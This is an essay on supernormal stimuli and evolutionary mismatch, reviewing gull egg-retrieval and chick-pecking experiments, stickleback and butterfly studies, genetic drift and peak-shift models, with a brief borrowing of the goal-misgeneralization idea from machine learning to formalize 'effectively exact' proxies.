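# Supernormal stimuli and evolutionary mismatch: did selected drives fail only outside the conditions they evolved in?

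## What does it mean to say that selected drives failed only in new environments?

A supernormal stimulus draws a stronger response than the natural stimulus for which the response evolved. In a textbook case from the 1950s and 1960s, the Dutch biologist Gerard Baerends replaced real eggs in a gull colony on the island of Terschelling with fake ones of many shapes and sizes. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, gulls left a flat egg lying beside the nest but worked hard to retrieve a big dummy with rounded corners. This effort does nothing for the gull's reproduction, because no chick hatches from a dummy.

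Writers on human behaviour have borrowed the term. *An Attempt to Explain Visual Aesthetic Appreciation*, for instance, lists chocolate and pornography as supernormal stimuli. A common explanation for both the gulls' behaviour and people's is that the urge worked well in the world in which it evolved and went wrong only when giant eggs, chocolate or contraceptives were introduced. That explanation may be right, but it makes several claims, and each needs its own evidence.

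### Fitness, drives, cues and proxies

Over many generations, natural selection favours traits that raise inclusive fitness. An organism's inclusive fitness is its effect on the number of copies of its genes in later generations, through its own offspring and those of its relatives. Relatives count because they are likely to carry the same genes, so a bird can raise its inclusive fitness by feeding its sister's chicks, as well as by feeding its own.

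Animals act on drives, which are evolved motivations or preferences such as hunger or the urge to incubate eggs. Drives respond to cues, which are perceivable features such as size, sweetness or polarized light. Robertson and Hutto (2006), in *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*, explain that animals depend on cues because they often cannot know the consequences of a choice when they have to make it. A bird choosing where to breed, for example, can see how green the leaves are but not how many insects will be there later in the season. Cues are thus usually only indirect signs of the fitness benefit that led selection to favour the choice.

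A proxy is something an animal pursues in place of another thing because the two occurred together during selection. For the gull, size and roundness are cues, the urge to retrieve and incubate is a drive, and a nest full of big round objects is a proxy for a nest full of chicks.

None of this requires the gull to have fitness as a goal. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, argue that organisms blindly execute programs they inherited, and that biologists go wrong when they treat "the goal of evolution" as the animal's goal. Evolutionary psychologists therefore call organisms adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximizers. An adaptation is an inherited feature that spread because it solved a recurring problem for the organism's ancestors. A fitness-maximizer would work out which act leaves the most gene copies in each new situation, whereas an adaptation-executer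 responds to the cues in front of it with whatever behavior its inherited machinery produces. An observer may have trouble telling the two apart as long as the present resembles the past.

Tooby and Cosmides illustrate the difference with Israeli kibbutzim, communal settlements where unrelated boys and girls grew up together in small groups from the earliest ages and later showed little sexual interest in one another. The proposed explanation is a mechanism against incest that responds to shared early childhood as a cue of kinship. The cue was reliable among ancestral foragers, but in the kibbutz it was present between non-relatives, so the mechanism reduced desire for suitable partners. Kibbutz teenagers knew who was related to whom, and a fitness-maximizer with that knowledge would have had no reason to avoid these partners.

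Some biologists have preferred to explain behaviour as maximizing reproductive success. Tooby and Cosmides quote the primatologist Robin Dunbar, who suggested in 1988 that social behaviour varies within a species because animals follow one underlying rule, such as rearing as many offspring as possible to maturity, in different circumstances. Researchers who take this view would look for a hidden benefit in avoiding one's kibbutz playmates as sexual partners. Tooby and Cosmides object that such a benefit can always be found if one adds enough special circumstances. The objection is fair, but a vanished ancestral world can also be used to explain almost anything, unless researchers say what that world was like and how one could check.

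### What a claim of mismatch has to show

Evolutionary mismatch is harm that arises when a trait that evolved in one environment operates in another. In *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It*, Lloyd, Rao and colleagues (2024) split a mismatch claim into a trait (T), the environment in which it evolved (E1) and a different environment in which it does harm (E2). Anyone who claims a mismatch has to identify T, show how it affected its bearers in E1, and show that it is relatively harmful in E2.

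Their model case is aquatic insects. Adults searching for water often fly to solar panels and lay their eggs there, which ends the lineage. T is attraction to surfaces that reflect polarized light (light whose waves vibrate mainly in one direction), E1 is the water surfaces of the past, and E2 is the artificial surfaces of the present. In 2010 Horváth and colleagues compared the polarization of light from panels and from water and gave several species a choice between surfaces. Light from the panels was more strongly polarized, and the insects preferred them. Adding white, non-polarizing borders made the panels 10 to 26 times less attractive. This suggests the researchers had the cue roughly right, since it is hard to see why the borders would work otherwise.

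Human cases are harder to analyze, often because T is hard to identify. Lloyd and colleagues give the example of atherosclerosis, the clogging of the arteries. The disease may never have occurred in the human E1. If so, it can't be the trait that evolved there and must result from older traits meeting something in modern life. Researchers would then have to identify both. Overeating raises the same problem, because the candidate for T is an appetite or a taste, and overeating is its result when food is cheap.

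For Tooby and Cosmides, the ancestral environment (E1) is a statistical composite of the conditions that bore on one particular adaptation, not the African savannah at some date in the Stone Age, as many people picture it. Each condition is weighted by how often ancestors met it and how much it affected their fitness. The composite for the human eye therefore differs from the one for language. The composite also includes variation, so if ancestral temperatures swung widely, the swings belong to E1 and a cold winter is not a new condition. Throughout, "ancestral conditions" means the range and frequency of situations in which selection shaped a given drive.

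The scheme can apply even if the trait (T) was not useful in the original environment (E1). Birds on remote islands often lose their fear of mammalian predators, perhaps because fearlessness left more time for other activities, or perhaps because mutations accumulated while there were no predators to select against them. Either way, the birds are in trouble when rats or cats arrive. But the claim that selected drives failed *only* in new environments implies that they worked in the old ones, so a mismatch that began with a useless trait does not support it.

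Harm can mean lower fitness or lower welfare. Lloyd and colleagues usually measure it by fitness, but they also count harm to welfare, such as a disease that spoils someone's last years but hardly affects how many descendants they have. Welfare can even improve while fitness falls, since a couple who use contraception may have fewer descendants and live better for it. So evidence that a food makes people ill or unhappy is not by itself evidence that it lowers their reproduction, and fitness is the relevant measure of whether a drive has failed to do what it was selected for.

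### Two kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a change between the situations that shaped a system and those in which it later acts. Such a change can make a drive fail in two ways. A cue may take a value beyond the ancestral range, as when a gull meets an egg larger than any gull has laid. Or a cue of ordinary strength may no longer go with what it used to. In sex with contraception, the partner and the desire may be the same as they would have been fifty thousand years ago, but no child follows. In the kibbutz, children did grow up together, but a shared childhood no longer indicated kinship.

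Robertson and Hutto describe similar possibilities for ecological traps, which are habitats that animals prefer even though they do worse there than in other available habitats. For example, a bird that judges habitats by their shrubs would choose a poor habitat over a better one if someone planted the poor one with shrubs at a density never found in nature. Another bird might choose where to settle by looking for fresh green leaves. If forest managers sprayed part of a wood against insects, the leaves there would stay green but the insects the bird eats would be gone, and it would be as likely to settle there as in the rest of the wood. If the spray also made the leaves glisten, so that they looked fresher and greener than normal, the bird would prefer the sprayed part.

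Their classification is based on what has changed in the habitat, so it doesn't match the division between extreme cues and broken links. Suppose someone plants shrubs in the poor habitat, but only up to a *normal* density. The cue there is now stronger, but the bird sees only what its ancestors saw every spring. A normal density of shrubs used to go with a good place to live, and now it goes with a poor one. This is therefore a broken link, like contraception, even though planting strengthened the cue.

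The two kinds of case need different explanations. Gulls did not evolve among giant eggs, so selection had no chance to correct their response to them, but we still have to explain why that response is so strong. With contraception, the response is the one selection favoured. To serve fitness better, a person would need to know that the act will not lead to a child and have a drive that responds to that knowledge. Real cases can combine the two. Solar panels, for example, polarize light more strongly than water does, and there is no water where they are.

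### What "effectively exact" would mean

The defensible claim is that drives matched fitness imperfectly in ancestral conditions, but so closely that the difference hardly mattered. A machine learning paper, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025), offers a way to make this precise. It studies goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue a proxy instead of the intended goal. Its running example is a simulated mouse in a maze. Training rewards the mouse for reaching the cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" is a good proxy for "go to the cheese".

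In a maze with the cheese in the corner, every best route to the corner is also a best route to the cheese, so training there never penalizes a mouse for seeking the corner (the proxy) instead of the cheese (the real goal). A maze with the cheese elsewhere is a distinguishing situation, in which following the proxy and following the real goal require different acts. Let *α* be the share of distinguishing mazes in training and *β* the larger share after training. Suppose the total reward in any maze ranges from 0 to 1. A mouse that always takes a best route to the corner loses nothing in the ordinary mazes and at most 1 in each distinguishing one, so its average loss in training is at most *α*.

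Real training never finds exactly the best behaviour. If it accepts any behaviour within some tolerance *ε* of the best, and *α* is no larger than *ε*, the corner-seeker can pass. Suppose a distinguishing maze is one in which a proxy-follower can lose more than some amount *C*. Then the corner-seeker's average loss after training can exceed *β* times *C*. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such a proxy-follower can survive training, but not that training tends to produce one.

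The same reasoning applies if fitness replaces reward and ancestral conditions replace training. The average fitness lost per encounter by following a proxy in E1 is then *α* × *c*, where *α* is the share of encounters that were distinguishing situations and *c* is the average fitness lost in each of those. If, to use invented numbers, one in every thousand objects a gull retrieved was not an egg, and each mistake lost the gull 1 per cent of a season's chicks, the average loss per retrieval would be one hundred-thousandth of a season's chicks. A proxy was effectively exact if distinguishing situations in E1 were so rare, or mistakes in them did so little harm, that following the proxy hardly reduced fitness.

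Some cues fall well short of this standard. Lloyd and colleagues describe an aquatic insect that has always lived among both ponds with fish and ponds without. It has evolved to prefer the fishless ones, but in every generation some larvae still end up among fish and die in large numbers. The insect makes this mistake often, even though its environment has not changed.

A loss of "almost no fitness" is harder to define for selection than for the mouse's training, because training ends, whereas selection continues for as long as the lineage does. A disadvantage too slight to notice in one bird's life can add up over thousands of generations if a rival variant does better.

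### Two readings of the miss

Animals do not, as a rule, pursue fitness as such, and there are two accounts of why selection left them with other goals.

According to the generalization reading, drives matched fitness across ancestral conditions and stopped matching it only when conditions changed. The gull that prefers a giant egg would then be like the mouse in the corner, following a proxy that had done its ancestors almost no harm.

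On the complexity reading, selection did not produce a drive for fitness because that goal, or the concept behind it, is too complex to specify and build into an organism. Selection could produce only separate drives for food, sex and eggs, which would have fallen short of a drive for fitness even if environments had never changed.

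## What did the experiments with oversized eggs and painted bills find?

The classic experiments began in the 1930s with ground-nesting birds. Tinbergen (1948) noted in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* that gulls and many other ground-nesting birds will try to incubate all sorts of objects as long as they are rounded. In 1937 Otto Koehler and Anna Zagarus published tests on the ringed plover, a small shorebird that lays buff eggs with brown spots. In the best-known result, the plovers preferred white eggs with black spots, which have stronger contrast, to eggs of the normal pattern.

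Niko Tinbergen, a Dutch biologist who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on animal behaviour, described the giant egg experiment in *The Study of Instinct* (1951). He gave oystercatchers, black-and-white wading birds, a choice of three eggs: a normal oystercatcher egg, one the size of a herring gull's egg, and one twice as long and twice as wide as a herring gull's. The birds mostly chose the largest. They also preferred a clutch of five eggs to their usual three.

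Some later accounts exaggerate the size of the egg. Orange Pill Wiki's *The Egg and the Volleyball* describes a bird sitting on a volleyball, and a biology textbook from Macmillan reports that a goose responds more strongly to a soccer ball than to a normal egg. A herring gull's egg is about 7 cm long and 5 cm wide, so Tinbergen's largest egg would have measured about 14 cm by 10 cm. That is enormous for an oystercatcher, but a volleyball is 21 cm across and has about seven times the volume. The difference matters because the textbook generalizes that many birds respond most strongly to the largest round object they are given. Tinbergen's test of three eggs can't establish that, and later work on gulls suggests that large size also deters birds.

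### Herring gull eggs

A bird that picks the larger of two eggs may simply prefer the side that egg is on. Noble and Lehrman's *Egg Recognition by the Laughing Gull* describes this problem in a New Jersey colony in 1938. They put a deep nest on one side of a gull's nest site and a shallow nest on the other, with identical eggs in both, and swapped the nests between trials. Each time, the gull first sat where the deep nest had been on the previous trial, then moved to the deep nest some seconds later. It had learned the deep nest's position and apparently could tell the nests apart only by touch. An observer who recorded only the first move would have concluded that the gull preferred shallow nests.

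Gerard Baerends and his colleagues at Groningen found similar habits in herring gulls, which they studied for twelve breeding seasons between 1951 and 1974, according to Ruwet (1999), in *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)*. They usually laid two dummy eggs on the rim of a nest and recorded which one the gull rolled in first. Many gulls favoured one side of the rim, so the team measured how much larger the dummy on the other side had to be before the gull would choose it. They used the same method to compare other features on a common scale. If a green dummy attracted gulls as strongly as a somewhat larger brown one, for example, the difference in size measured the effect of the colour.

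The team called this "playing chess with the gulls". Delius (1984), reviewing Baerends and Drent's monograph *The Herring Gull and its Egg*, thought the procedure better than mass screening but complained that the book did not explain it well enough for others to repeat it easily. Judging from the published protocols, Delius also thought the experimenters had made many arbitrary decisions. The results depend on the experimenters' long experience with the birds and are harder to check as a result.

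The dummies in the size series ranged from half to twice the length of a normal egg, or from one-eighth to eight times its volume. The larger a dummy was, the more likely a gull was to retrieve it. But the gulls also had a weaker tendency to prefer dummies of normal size. Baerends and his colleagues thought, from the gulls' behaviour, that this was because large dummies frightened the birds as well as attracting them.

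Tinbergen had seen a similar conflict over colour. When he gave a herring gull a wooden egg of normal size and shape but painted bright red, the bird repeatedly began to sit down, then stopped and pecked hard at the egg. He thought the shape prompted the gull to sit and the colour prompted it to peck. If the urge to sit lasted long enough for the gull to settle, the gull stayed, because it was now responding to the feel of the egg. A gull's response to a dummy can therefore depend on several drives, and a preference measured at the rim of the nest reflects their combined effect.

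Accounts differ on whether colours other than red matter. Tinbergen found that blue, yellow, black and white eggs worked equally well, and the University of Groningen, describing Baerends's collection of about two hundred fake eggs, reports that colour did not interest the gulls. But according to Delius's summary of the monograph, the gulls preferred green, then brown, yellow, blue and finally red. Some gulls stopped incubating when given the worst colours. The paired tests were better at detecting small differences, so the order is probably real, although the team did not match its paints to the colour scale it had used to describe real eggs.

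Gulls also preferred dummies with dark speckles on a light background, and the more numerous and the smaller the speckles, the better. Dummies that were too long or too broad did slightly worse than those of normal proportions, and cylinders and prisms did worse again, but gulls still rolled these in and incubated them.

The effects of size, shape, colour and speckling seemed to add up. This fitted the "rule of heterogeneous summation", which Tinbergen and others had already drawn from work on fish and butterflies. It holds that the strength of a response depends on the combined effect of several separate features. Under this rule, an excess in one feature of a dummy can make up for a fault in another. The Groningen team used its results to build an egg one and a half times the size of a real one, with normal proportions, a green background and dense dark speckles. Gulls clearly preferred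 it to real eggs.

That comparison with real eggs is essential because a gull that prefers a large dummy to a small one may still prefer an ordinary egg to both. The team's standard dummies were meant to copy natural eggs but were less effective, and Delius found no adequate explanation for this in the book. Noble and Lehrman made plaster eggs of the right size, colour and pattern for laughing gulls, but the birds chose real eggs in all six tests, perhaps because of some difference in texture or smell.

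The gulls' favourite egg differed from their own in more than size. For instance, they preferred green to brown, although brown was close to the most common background colour of real eggs. Delius points out that herring gulls, unlike some other species, are under no selective pressure to recognize their eggs precisely. If a gull's own eggs are normally the only egg-like things in its nest, a rough preference does it little harm. In the terms set out earlier, distinguishing situations would have been rare, so the preference could have been quite inaccurate and still effectively exact.

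It is also unclear how much of the preference was inherited. Gulls made to incubate unusual dummy eggs later preferred to retrieve dummies of that kind, unless this conflicted with a strong existing preference. Noble and Lehrman admitted that they could not separate learned from innate responses in wild birds, and suggested that a proper test would need birds breeding for the first time, with their eggs removed as soon as they were laid.

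### The red patch and the striped rod

This is much less of a problem with newly hatched chicks, because an experimenter can incubate the eggs and test the chicks before they have seen a parent. A herring gull has a yellow bill with a red patch near the tip of the lower half. Chicks peck at the patch, and the parent responds by regurgitating food.

In 1937 Friedrich Goethe showed four chicks two stuffed gull heads, one with the natural red patch on its bill and one with the patch painted over in yellow. Two chicks taken from the nest pecked 66 times at the natural head and 26 times at the other, and two incubator-hatched chicks also favoured the natural head. Tinbergen considered this proof that the patch mattered, but noted that nobody had yet tried patches of other colours.

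In Tinbergen's original data, published in Dutch in 1948, chicks pecked more at a model with a black patch than at one with a red patch, as ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) point out in *Tinbergen revisited*. Tinbergen later attributed this to a flaw in his method. He had shown the red-patched model more often than any of the others, so the chicks could have grown tired of it, and he adjusted the figures to allow for this. The corrected result became famous, although he never ran the experiment that would have justified the correction.

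Ten Cate and colleagues tested Tinbergen's explanation using replicas of his models. They first repeated his procedure, showing the model with the red patch more often than the others, and again red was not the favourite. The chicks' interest in the red model fell disproportionately during this experiment, as Tinbergen had supposed. When the researchers then showed all the models equally often, red moved to the top and the others kept their ranking. Tinbergen was right about the chicks, but for sixty years the evidence for his claim came from adjusting data that had shown otherwise.

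The red dot was not necessary for pecking. Chicks pecked readily at a black patch, and Goethe's chicks pecked at a bill with no visible patch. A Macmillan textbook page, *Ethologists focused on the behavior of animals in their natural environment*, goes further than either experiment by stating that the dot was necessary.

The supernormal stimulus for herring gull chicks was a long, thin red rod with three white bands near its pointed tip, which looks very little like a gull. Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck reported in 1950 that the chicks pecked at it most, but they did not test the difference statistically. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, did so with a closely related species on Flat Holm, an island in the Bristol Channel, and confirmed the effect. In one experiment, 31 incubator-hatched chicks pecked at the rod an average of 21.7 times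 in 30 seconds, about 27 per cent more than the 17.1 pecks at a flat card model of an adult's head in profile.

Tinbergen and Perdeck had suggested that the rod resembles the parent's bill as a chick crouching in the nest would see it from below. To test this, Ross-Smith included a model of the head as seen from underneath. It drew 16.2 pecks, no more than the ordinary profile, which counts against their suggestion.

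Two further experiments, with 22 chicks each, tested the rod's four features individually. In one, Ross-Smith added a single feature of the rod to an ordinary model head. In the other, each model had only three of the four features. The figures are average pecks in 30 seconds.

| Feature | Ordinary head with only this feature added | Head with the other three features but not this one |
|---|---|---|
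| White stripes | 17.1 | 14.1 |
| Red bill | 13.9 | 17.6 |
| Extra length | 11.1 | 18.9 |
| Thinness | 10.5 | 22.3 |
| *For comparison: ordinary head* | 10.4 | 20.1 |
| *For comparison: striped rod* | 20.9 | 22.0 |

The stripes accounted for most of the effect. The first experiment also fits the rule of summation well, since the gains from the four separate features add up to about 11 pecks and the whole rod drew 10.5 more than the ordinary head. In the second experiment, however, a long, thin, red bill without stripes drew about six fewer pecks than the ordinary head, which simple addition would not predict.

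The rod drew twice as many pecks as the ordinary head in the first experiment, but only about two more in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant. The rod's score hardly changed between the experiments, while the ordinary head's doubled. Ross-Smith suggests that the second series, made up mostly of very attractive models, had raised the chicks' general level of pecking. If so, the strength of a supernormal stimulus depends partly on what else the animal has just seen, and any single figure for it may mislead.

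The preference for thin rods also had limits. Ross-Smith offered 54 chicks rods made from knitting needles between 1 and 12 mm thick. Pecking peaked at 3 to 4.5 mm, with about 18.6 pecks, and fell to 13.3 for the thinnest rod and 15.7 for the thickest.

The chicks may not have taken the rod for a bill. Michael Conover and Don Miller found in 1981 that gull chicks peeped at models that looked like a parent's head but were fairly quiet in front of rods, which they pecked vigorously. Conover and Miller concluded that the chicks saw the rods as food. Worms and small fish can be long, thin, reddish and banded, so it makes sense for a chick to peck at things that look like that. On this view, the rod resembles a worm, and comparing it with a parent's bill means comparing two different responses.

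### Butterflies and fish

Some butterflies respond this way too. In 1958, as Ross-Smith recounts, Magnus reported that male silver-washed fritillaries, which are orange woodland butterflies, respond more strongly when the flashing pattern of a female's beating wings is artificially speeded up. Males of this species also favour intense orange in mates and flowers. Freeman (1998), in *Butterflies as Signal Receivers*, measured the electrical response of the butterflies' retinas to different wavelengths and found no special sensitivity to orange that would explain this preference. Freeman could not rule out that the males had simply learned to prefer the colour of the most common females.

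Female three-spined sticklebacks show the effect with body size. In a test from the late 1980s, females saw two dummy males at once on a carousel that roughly imitated a courting male's circling. The larger dummy was 25 per cent longer than the largest males in the females' own population, and they followed it more. They divided their attention between the dummies roughly in proportion to the area each presented to the eye. The test shows that the preference for larger males extends beyond the natural size range, but because both males were dummies, it does not show that a female would leave a live male for a large model.

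Simultaneous choices of this kind can give misleading results, as Tinbergen had found with another butterfly, the grayling. Males have scent organs on their wings, and he tested whether these help them win over females. When he put females with a mixture of normal males and males without scent organs, both kinds mated equally often. When he presented the two kinds in turn, the normal males did markedly better. Tinbergen's explanation was that a normal male's scent aroused the female, who then accepted whichever male reached her. An animal may thus approach one object because another has excited it, and someone recording only its choices would attribute the effect to the wrong object.

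### From choices to lost offspring

Almost all of these experiments measured which object an animal went to first, or how often it pecked or followed. Such a choice need not harm the animal. When Noble and Lehrman offered laughing gulls a clutch of lighter eggs beside their own, the birds hesitated, sat on the lighter eggs and then rolled their own eggs in with them, so they kept their whole clutch. A chick that pecks at a knitting needle for half a minute also loses very little, and Ross-Smith found that chicks quickly adjust their pecking with experience.

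A giant egg would lower a gull's reproduction only if it pushed real eggs out of the nest, kept them from being warmed properly, or kept the parent on the nest when it should be feeding chicks. To find out, researchers would have to leave dummies in some nests until the end of the season and compare how many young fledged there and in untouched nests nearby. The retrieval tests did not do this, and a gull that rolls in a giant dummy but goes on warming three eggs of its own may raise as many chicks as its neighbours.

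## Why does a preference shaped by normal eggs keep rising for larger ones?

Natural eggs vary much less in size than the dummies offered to gulls in experiments. *Selective Correlation of Egg Size with Chick in the Black-headed Gull* (Lundberg and Vaisanen, 1979) reports an average egg volume of 33.7 cubic centimetres in a Finnish colony, with a standard deviation of 2.6. An egg of twice the average volume would be about 13 standard deviations above the mean, so a gull would practically never see one. Yet the herring gulls in the Groningen experiments became more likely to retrieve dummies as the volume rose to eight times normal.

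Selection never acted on responses to giant eggs, so the explanation must lie in how gulls respond to ordinary eggs and how that response carries over to eggs far outside the normal size range.

### Selection against small eggs

One explanation is that selection acted against mistakes in only one direction. Staddon (1975), in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*, argued that undersized eggs were common and poor, so birds that favoured them lost offspring, but a preference for giant eggs did no harm because such eggs never occurred.

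Suppose one gull's preference rises with egg size up to the largest natural egg and then falls, while another's rises without limit. Both birds would rank every natural egg in the same order and leave the same number of chicks, so selection could not favor one preference over the other. The difference would appear only if an experimenter offered them a giant dummy egg.

This argument requires small eggs to be worth less than large ones, and in gulls they usually are. Herring gulls typically lay three eggs. The third is the smallest, and its chick is the most likely to die, but that chick also hatches last, which is a disadvantage in itself. Parsons (1970), in *Relationship between Egg Size and Post-hatching Chick Mortality in the Herring Gull*, separated the two effects by moving eggs between nests on the Isle of May in Scotland. Chicks from third eggs survived better when they hatched first,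 but still not as well as chicks from the first two eggs, so both egg size and hatching order seem to matter.

Lundberg and Vaisanen found that chick survival rose with egg size across the natural range, with no sign of a decline among the largest eggs. They put low wire fences around nests so that they could find the chicks each day, and recorded how many lived for a week. Of the chicks from eggs of 27 to 29 cubic centimetres, 54.5 per cent survived. The figure rose to 73.7 per cent for eggs of 30 to 32 cubic centimetres, 86.8 per cent for 33 to 35, and 94.5 per cent for 36 to 38. All 12 chicks from eggs of 39 to 41 cubic centimetres survived.

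Some of this difference may be due to the parents. J. W. F. Davis reported in 1975 that the link between egg size and survival in herring gulls disappeared in one year of a study, and suggested that the link reflected the mother's age. Lundberg and Vaisanen replied that Davis had little data, with only seven females for the effect of age. But Risch and Rohwer later moved whole clutches between herring gull nests and found that parents who laid heavier eggs were also better at keeping chicks alive (*Effects of parental quality and egg size on growth and survival*). The effect was clear in one of their two years and in both years combined. Parsons's comparison is less open to this objection because the three eggs in a clutch normally have the same parents.

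A more serious gap is that these studies measured the value of eggs but not the value of choosing between them. A gull that retrieves all three of its eggs gains nothing by preferring the largest. Selection could favour the preference only if gulls sometimes had to choose, perhaps because they had time to save only one egg or because small round objects near the nest were often not eggs. Nobody seems to have measured how often gulls face such a choice.

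Lundberg and Vaisanen infer that something must keep gulls from laying larger eggs despite the benefits of large eggs, and they suggest several disadvantages. A female needs more food to make large eggs, so she may lay later than the rest of the colony or have less energy left for incubation. All these disadvantages affect the female before or while she lays. They would not affect a gull that prefers a large egg already in front of it, so they don't undermine Staddon's asymmetry.

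### Mistakes too rare for selection to correct

Staddon's argument works even if giant eggs were very rare rather than absent. Suppose that in one of every million nests, a gull incubated a large, smooth object and lost its whole brood as a result. In the earlier notation, *α* is one in a million and *c* is a full brood, so a gull with this weakness loses on average 0.000001 of its offspring. Biologists call such a proportional difference in fitness a selection coefficient, *s*.

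In a small population, so small a difference may be too small for selection to act on, because genetic drift is stronger there. Drift is the change in how common genes are that happens by chance, when some animals have more offspring than others for reasons unrelated to their genes. In a population of *N* animals with two copies of each gene, a new mutation with no effect on fitness has a probability of 1/(2*N*) of eventually replacing every other version, as *Using equilibrium frequencies in models of sequence evolution* explains. For 10,000 animals, that is 0.00005.

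A common rule is that chance outweighs selection when *s* is well below 1/(2*N*). The gull's weakness for larger eggs lowers its fitness by only a fiftieth of that threshold. *Molecular Population Genetics* uses a threshold of 1/*N* instead, and the loss is a hundredth of that. The standard formula for a mutation's chance of spreading also shows that selection would have little effect, since a mutation that removed the weakness would be only about 2 per cent more likely to take over the population than one that didn't affect fitness.

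For selection to have much influence in this population, the mistake would have to occur in about one nest in 20,000, or the population would have to exceed half a million. The *N* in these calculations is the effective population size, which reflects how many animals contribute genes to later generations. According to *The Case for Junk DNA*, it is typically much lower than the number of animals alive, so even a common bird may fall short. A disadvantage this slight does not add up over the generations because chance outweighs it.

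This calculation explains why selection would not have removed a preference for giant eggs, but not why gulls have one. If drift alone had set the response to giant eggs, we would expect some species to ignore them and others to strongly prefer them. Something has to push the response upwards, and selection on responses to ordinary eggs is a plausible candidate, since the same genes and nerve cells presumably control the response to both kinds of egg.

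### Peak shift

Learned behaviour shows a similar bias, called peak shift. In 1959 H. M. Hanson trained pigeons to peck for food at a light with a wavelength of 550 nanometres, and not at a light of a slightly different wavelength. When Hanson then tried other wavelengths, the pigeons pecked most at one on the opposite side of 550 from the unrewarded light.

In the traditional explanation, from Kenneth Spence and Clark Hull, the animal learns a tendency to respond that is strongest at the rewarded stimulus and weakens on either side. It also learns a tendency not to respond, which is strongest at the unrewarded stimulus and weakens in a similar way. The animal's behaviour reflects the first tendency minus the second.

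To apply this to eggs, let a normal egg have size 10 and a poor one size 8. Let both tendencies follow bell curves with a width (standard deviation) of 2, and let the inhibitory one be half as strong. The response to an egg of size *x* is then

exp(−(*x* − 10)²/8) − ½ exp(−(*x* − 8)²/8).

| Egg size | Excitation | Inhibition | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
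| 10.6 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| 12 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| 20 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The response peaks near size 10.6. Just above size 10, the excitatory curve is nearly flat near its peak, while inhibition is still falling quickly. A slightly larger egg therefore produces only a little less excitation but much less inhibition. At still larger sizes, there is hardly any inhibition left to lose, so the response falls with the excitatory curve.

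Hanson also found that the peak moved further when the unrewarded light was closer to the rewarded one. The same happens with the eggs, where the peak is only about 0.2 above normal if the poor egg has size 6 instead of 8.

None of this explains a preference for giant eggs. Making inhibition as strong as excitation moves the peak only to about 11.1. Staddon's *Stimulus Control and Performance* argues that inhibitory curves should generally be flatter than excitatory ones, and if the inhibitory curve has a width of 3, the peak falls back to about 10.4. Both bell curves also fall towards zero, so their difference does too. The predicted response is almost zero at twice the normal size, whereas the Groningen gulls were still responding more strongly to dummies of twice the normal length.

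A small shift in preference can be useful. Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj (2005), in *Peak Shift Discrimination Learning as a Mechanism of Signal Evolution*, gave bumblebees rewarding and less rewarding artificial flowers that were easy to confuse. The bees came to prefer novel colours that were not typical of rewarding flowers but carried less risk of a mix-up. A gull that can't judge size exactly might do well to favour eggs a little above average, because they are less likely to be poor eggs that it has misjudged. But Lynn and colleagues describe the preference as "directional, but limited", and a limited shift has trouble explaining a preference that keeps rising with egg size.

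Scientific American's *Extreme Function* suggests that peak shift also helps explain extreme traits in evolution. For this to happen, the shift would probably have to repeat, with animals preferring mates slightly beyond the norm, the norm moving, and the preference moving again. Gulls seeing a giant dummy egg for the first time have not gone through this process.

### Size and intensity

Bell curves are based on the assumption that an animal's response depends on how similar a new stimulus is to a familiar one. Without a negative example, the response can then only fall as eggs become less like a normal egg. In *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, Ghirlanda and Enquist think this assumption is wrong for stimuli that vary in intensity, such as lights of different brightness or sounds of different loudness.

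In this model, a stimulus is described by how strongly it activates each receptor in a sense organ. The overlap between two stimuli is calculated by multiplying their activations of each receptor and adding up the results. An animal should respond more to a new stimulus the more it overlaps with the positive stimulus, and less the more it overlaps with the negative one.

Suppose a positive stimulus activates a single receptor at 0.6 and a negative stimulus activates it at 0.4. A new stimulus that activates the receptor at level *v* has an overlap of 0.6*v* with the first and 0.4*v* with the second. The response is the difference between the two, 0.2*v*. It rises from 0.12 for the positive stimulus itself to 0.16 for a stimulus that activates the receptor at 0.8, and reaches its maximum of 0.20 when the receptor is fully activated.

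When a light's wavelength changes, by contrast, some receptors become more active and others less, while total activity stays roughly the same. The overlap then has a peak, and the model produces the same limited peak shift that Hanson found in pigeons.

Experiments on intensity support this. In a 1975 study, one group of rats learned to respond to a noise of 78 decibels and not to one of 87, and another group learned the reverse. In both groups, responses rose steadily from the noise the rats had learned not to respond to towards the one they had learned to respond to, and kept rising beyond it. The rats extended whatever difference they had learned rather than showing a general preference for loud noise, since the group trained to respond to 78 decibels responded more to quieter sounds.

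Inherited responses can follow the same pattern. Male grayling butterflies pursued darker dummy females more often, and herring gulls preferred the lighter of two grey eggs, although they did not reliably prefer a white one. Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) reviewed research on animals from insects to humans in *A century of generalization* and found that responses often rise steadily along intensity dimensions, with little difference between learned and inherited responses. They saw no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal stimulation. Simple artificial neural networks also generalize in these ways.

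The model may also explain why the ringed plovers preferred white eggs with black spots. If the normal egg is the positive stimulus and the brownish ground is the negative one, the plover should favour eggs that differ from the ground in the same ways as a normal egg but more strongly, with paler pale parts and darker dark parts. Ghirlanda and Enquist treat this explanation as provisional because the plover experiment did not include the other patterns needed to test it. For example, their model predicts that a plover will prefer a plain egg the colour of the ground to a dark egg with pale speckles.

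Size is less clearly a form of intensity. A larger egg stimulates more of the retina, so total stimulation rises. But the simplest version of the model multiplies each receptor's activation by its activation from a normal egg, which is zero for the extra receptors. They therefore add nothing, and the response to larger eggs would level off. A steady rise requires the additional assumption that later stages of vision combine signals from many receptors into something like a measure of total area. That is plausible, and Ghirlanda and Enquist propose that kind of processing to explain responses to tilted lines.

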